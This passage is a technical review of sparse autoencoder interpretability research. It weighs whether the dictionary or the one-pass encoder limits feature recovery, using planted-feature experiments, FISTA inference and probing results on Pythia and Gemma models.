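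With 5,000 features, neither the SAEs nor dictionary learning with FISTA found the right directions. Cosine similarities were only about 0.2 to 0.35, and random atoms would do about as well. In 125 dimensions, the closest of 5,000 random directions to a given feature has a cosine similarity of about 0.3. The SAEs' supports were almost entirely wrong too:

| SAE, 5,000 features | Active latents | Precision | Correct latents, out of 10 |
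|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | about 120 | 0.009 | about 1 |
| JumpReLU | about 300 | 0.005 | about 1.5 |
| TopK | about 10 | 0.03 | about 0.3 |

Refitting the active latents by least squares lowered the MCC further, since better values for the wrong atoms don't help.

### New combinations of known features

Barin-Pacela and colleagues claim that SAE encoders fail on unfamiliar combinations of features. To test this, they split the features into two halves. The first feature appears only with features from one half in training, and only with features from the other half in the test. A logistic classifier trained on each method's codes predicts whether the first feature's strength is above 0.5.

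The three-atom example shows why this is hard for a linear readout. If training never pairs feature 1 with feature 3, a readout can use the row (1, 0.577), which reads feature 1's strength exactly when feature 2 is also active but subtracts feature 3's strength when feature 3 is active. If the test pairs feature 1 at strength 0.8 with feature 3 at strength 0.4, the reading is 0.4, so the classifier wrongly puts feature 1 below 0.5. If both strengths are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, a classifier that was perfect on the training combinations is right on only 62.5% of the new ones, and all its errors are misses.

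With the true dictionary, FISTA's codes gave an accuracy of about 97% on the new combinations at every size. When FISTA learned its own dictionary, accuracy was 92% for up to 500 features, compared with 83% for a linear probe on the raw activations. SAE codes offered no consistent advantage over the raw activations.

A smaller experiment shows that even a more powerful shared encoder can fail on unusual inputs, without a bad dictionary being the cause. Barin-Pacela and colleagues planted three features in two dimensions and gave the SAE's encoder an extra hidden layer of 256 units. On the feature combinations used in training, this encoder recovered the true codes almost perfectly, so the dictionary's atoms could hardly have been badly wrong. On the withheld combination, it was completely wrong and assigned every input to a combination from training.

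### How far the dictionary result can be trusted

The conclusion that the dictionary is the bottleneck depends on SAEs that may have been poorly trained. With few planted features, the ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs activated about 90% of their latents, so their codes weren't sparse. If 90 of 100 latents are active and only 10 features are present, precision can't exceed 0.11. With 90 active latents in 47 dimensions, almost any dictionary can reconstruct the activations well, so training does little to push the dictionary toward the true atoms.

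The likely cause is a weak sparsity penalty. The SAEs trained with a coefficient of 0.0001, while FISTA used 0.1. Barin-Pacela and colleagues acknowledge this thousandfold difference and repeat the frozen-dictionary test with many values of λ for FISTA. This checks whether FISTA used the SAE's atoms properly, but not whether a stronger penalty during training would have given the SAE better atoms. JumpReLU's decline with more data also suggests a training problem.

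Too little data may explain the failure at large sizes. With 5,000 examples and 10 active features per example, each feature appears about 500 times if there are 100 features, but only about 10 times if there are 5,000. In the test with 100 features, FISTA's dictionary learning also failed when each feature appeared about 10 times, and it succeeded when each appeared about 100 times. Barin-Pacela and colleagues varied the amount of data only for 100 features, so their results don't establish that dictionary learning fails at 5,000 features for any other reason.

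The paper also contradicts itself on three points that matter here:

- **Gains from replacing the encoder.** The main comparison finds no meaningful improvement, but a broader set of results describes consistent improvements, especially on new combinations. In the test with different values of λ, FISTA raised the MCC of some SAEs with 5,000 latents from about 0.25 to 0.40.
- **TopK with 100 features.** Its MCC is about 0.87 in one experiment and 0.35–0.45 in another with the same number of features and active features.
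- **TopK's atoms at scale.** The paper's discussion has their advantage disappearing at 5,000 features, with cosine similarities of 0.2–0.35. A description of the measurements across sizes puts them above 0.9 throughout.

The last of these could reverse the conclusion for TopK. If its atoms really stay above 0.9 while only 3% of its active latents are correct, the encoder causes most of the missed features.

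Results on other planted data depend heavily on the training setup. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained four kinds of SAE on SynthSAEBench's 16,384 features and measured how closely the learned directions matched the true ones. With k = 100, TopK had a similarity of 0.825, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka scored between 0.375 and 0.499. An SAE with a one-pass encoder therefore doesn't have to fail on thousands of features. Matryoshka was the worst of the four in this test, although SynthSAEBench, using its own settings, found it closest to the true features. Because the comparisons are this sensitive to settings, a few training runs can't support a general claim about one-pass encoders.

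### Probing real language models

Planted features may be simpler than those of a language model, so researchers on both sides also train probes on language-model activations. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, by Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues, tested whether SAE latents improve probing on 113 datasets. For each dataset, the researchers chose the method with the best validation score, first from five ordinary probing methods and then from a set that also included SAE probes. Adding SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score on Gemma 2 9B and gave no meaningful improvement when training data was scarce or unbalanced. In a direct comparison on mislabelled data, SAE probes did no better than logistic regression. Overall, SAE probes beat the baselines on 2.2% of the datasets.

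SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression when the test text differed from the training text. One latent detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, scoring 0.99, where 0.5 is chance. Its score fell to 0.64 on French translations of the prompts because it wasn't active on the French phrase.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues argue that such failures are evidence against the SAEs, not against sparse features themselves. The French example doesn't show whether the encoder or the dictionary is responsible. The encoder could miss a shared "living room" feature in an unfamiliar context, or the dictionary could lack a shared feature and have an atom only for the English phrase. Running per-sample inference on the French prompts with the same dictionary would help distinguish these explanations.

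Kantamneni and colleagues warn that even the model's true features might give a probe only a mild advantage, and suggest testing this where the features are known. On the planted data, where they are known, the true dictionary with FISTA clearly beat the linear probe on new combinations. But each label there depends on a single planted feature, which favours sparse codes more than most real tasks would.

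Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested real activations on eight text-classification datasets. Per-sample codes with a dictionary learned by FISTA were the only unsupervised codes to beat the raw activations of Pythia-70M. On Gemma 2 2B, they beat TopK SAEs on all eight datasets, though Barin-Pacela and colleagues don't claim that they beat raw activations there. The Pythia experiment used only 50,000 training tokens, a ten-thousandth of the 500 million that SAEBench used for its SAEs, and an SAE trained on so little text is a weak baseline. The methods also differ in both dictionary and inference, so better probing results can't show which one improved.

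### How a weak encoder can spoil the dictionary

When the encoder wrongly sets a latent to zero, training does not update that latent's atom and moves the active atoms toward the part of the activation that the reconstruction misses, so an encoder error can cause a dictionary error.

Suppose the dictionary in the three-atom example starts out correct. For x = 1·d1 + 0.4·d2, the encoder returns (0.8, 0, 0), which leaves an error of (0, 0.346). The error comes from the second feature, but only the first latent is active, so training rotates the first atom toward the second feature. Solving for the code with λ = 0.05 gives (0.9, 0.3, 0) instead, and the gradient on the first atom is then less than a third as large.

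Suppose the first feature appears alone half the time and with the second feature, in these proportions, the other half. If the encoder's rows follow the atoms, the reconstruction error is smallest when the first atom has turned by 10 degrees. The second atom can stay correct because the second feature also appears by itself.

Replacing the encoder after training doesn't undo this. The table shows the codes on the tilted dictionary, using the sparsest exact fit as the per-sample code:

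| Input | True code | Encoder's code | Per-sample code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1·d1 + 0.4·d2 | (1, 0.4, 0) | (0.85, 0, 0) | (0.92, 0.22, 0) |
| 1·d1 | (1, 0, 0) | (0.98, 0, 0) | (1.13, 0, 0.23) |

Per-sample inference recovers the missing feature at about half its strength, but it also activates the third feature, which the input doesn't contain, to compensate for the tilt. A frozen-dictionary test would therefore show only a small or mixed benefit from better inference. That result would suggest that the dictionary was at fault, even though the encoder caused the damage during training.

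Some evidence supports this process. O'Neill and colleagues got a better dictionary by training with a stronger encoder. Barin-Pacela and colleagues took dictionaries from SAEs trained on 100 features and continued training them with FISTA. The TopK dictionary's MCC rose from 0.87 to 0.94 within five rounds of updates. ReLU and JumpReLU dictionaries eventually reached the same MCC as dictionaries trained with FISTA from random atoms. The data was therefore sufficient to correct the atoms, but SAE training had failed to use it. Switching to FISTA changed the penalty and the atom updates as well as the inference, so the result doesn't prove that the encoder alone caused the errors in the atoms.

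A one-pass encoder doesn't always spoil the dictionary. If the first feature appeared as often with the second as with the third, the two pulls on its atom would cancel. Most of the planted combinations are random, which may be why TopK learned good atoms for 100 features. For the same reason, the weak penalty is a more likely cause of the bad ReLU and JumpReLU dictionaries than interference is. In language, many features regularly occur together, so the pulls are less likely to cancel.

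### Reconciling the two studies

O'Neill and colleagues measure the amortization gap by improving the inference while keeping the true dictionary. Barin-Pacela and colleagues improve the inference but keep the SAE's dictionary, so they measure how much an existing SAE would gain. If that dictionary is wrong, the gain can be small even when the amortization gap is not.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues didn't test a one-pass encoder on the true dictionary, but one can estimate how it would do. Take 5,000 random atoms in 125 dimensions, with 10 features active at strengths between 0 and 1. Let the encoder's rows equal the true atoms, and choose the threshold that gives the highest MCC, which is about 0.65. Treating the interference as roughly Gaussian gives an MCC of about 0.75. The other values below come from their test of different λ, for the SAEs that gained most from FISTA:

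| | SAE's dictionary | True dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| **One pass** | 0.25 | about 0.75 (estimated) |
| **FISTA** | 0.40 | 0.95 |

Correcting the dictionary alone would improve the MCC much more than correcting inference alone, which supports Barin-Pacela and colleagues' ranking for these SAEs. Even the low scores in the first column may overstate how much the SAEs had learned, because the best matching among thousands of rare features produces some correlation by chance.

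The encoder would still matter a great deal with a corrected dictionary. At a threshold of 0.65, the one-pass encoder misses about two thirds of the active features. The MCC reflects little of this because the missed features are the weaker ones. FISTA with λ = 0.1 would mainly miss features with strengths near or below 0.1. A trained encoder could choose better rows than those assumed here, but the theorem on one-pass encoders shows that it could not recover every code exactly.

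The small gains from ITO on some language-model SAEs are therefore weak evidence that their encoders are good. The gains would also be small if the encoder had missed features throughout training and the atoms had adapted to its mistakes. Distinguishing these cases requires retraining the dictionary with better inference, at the same sparsity and on the same data, which neither study has done for a large language model.
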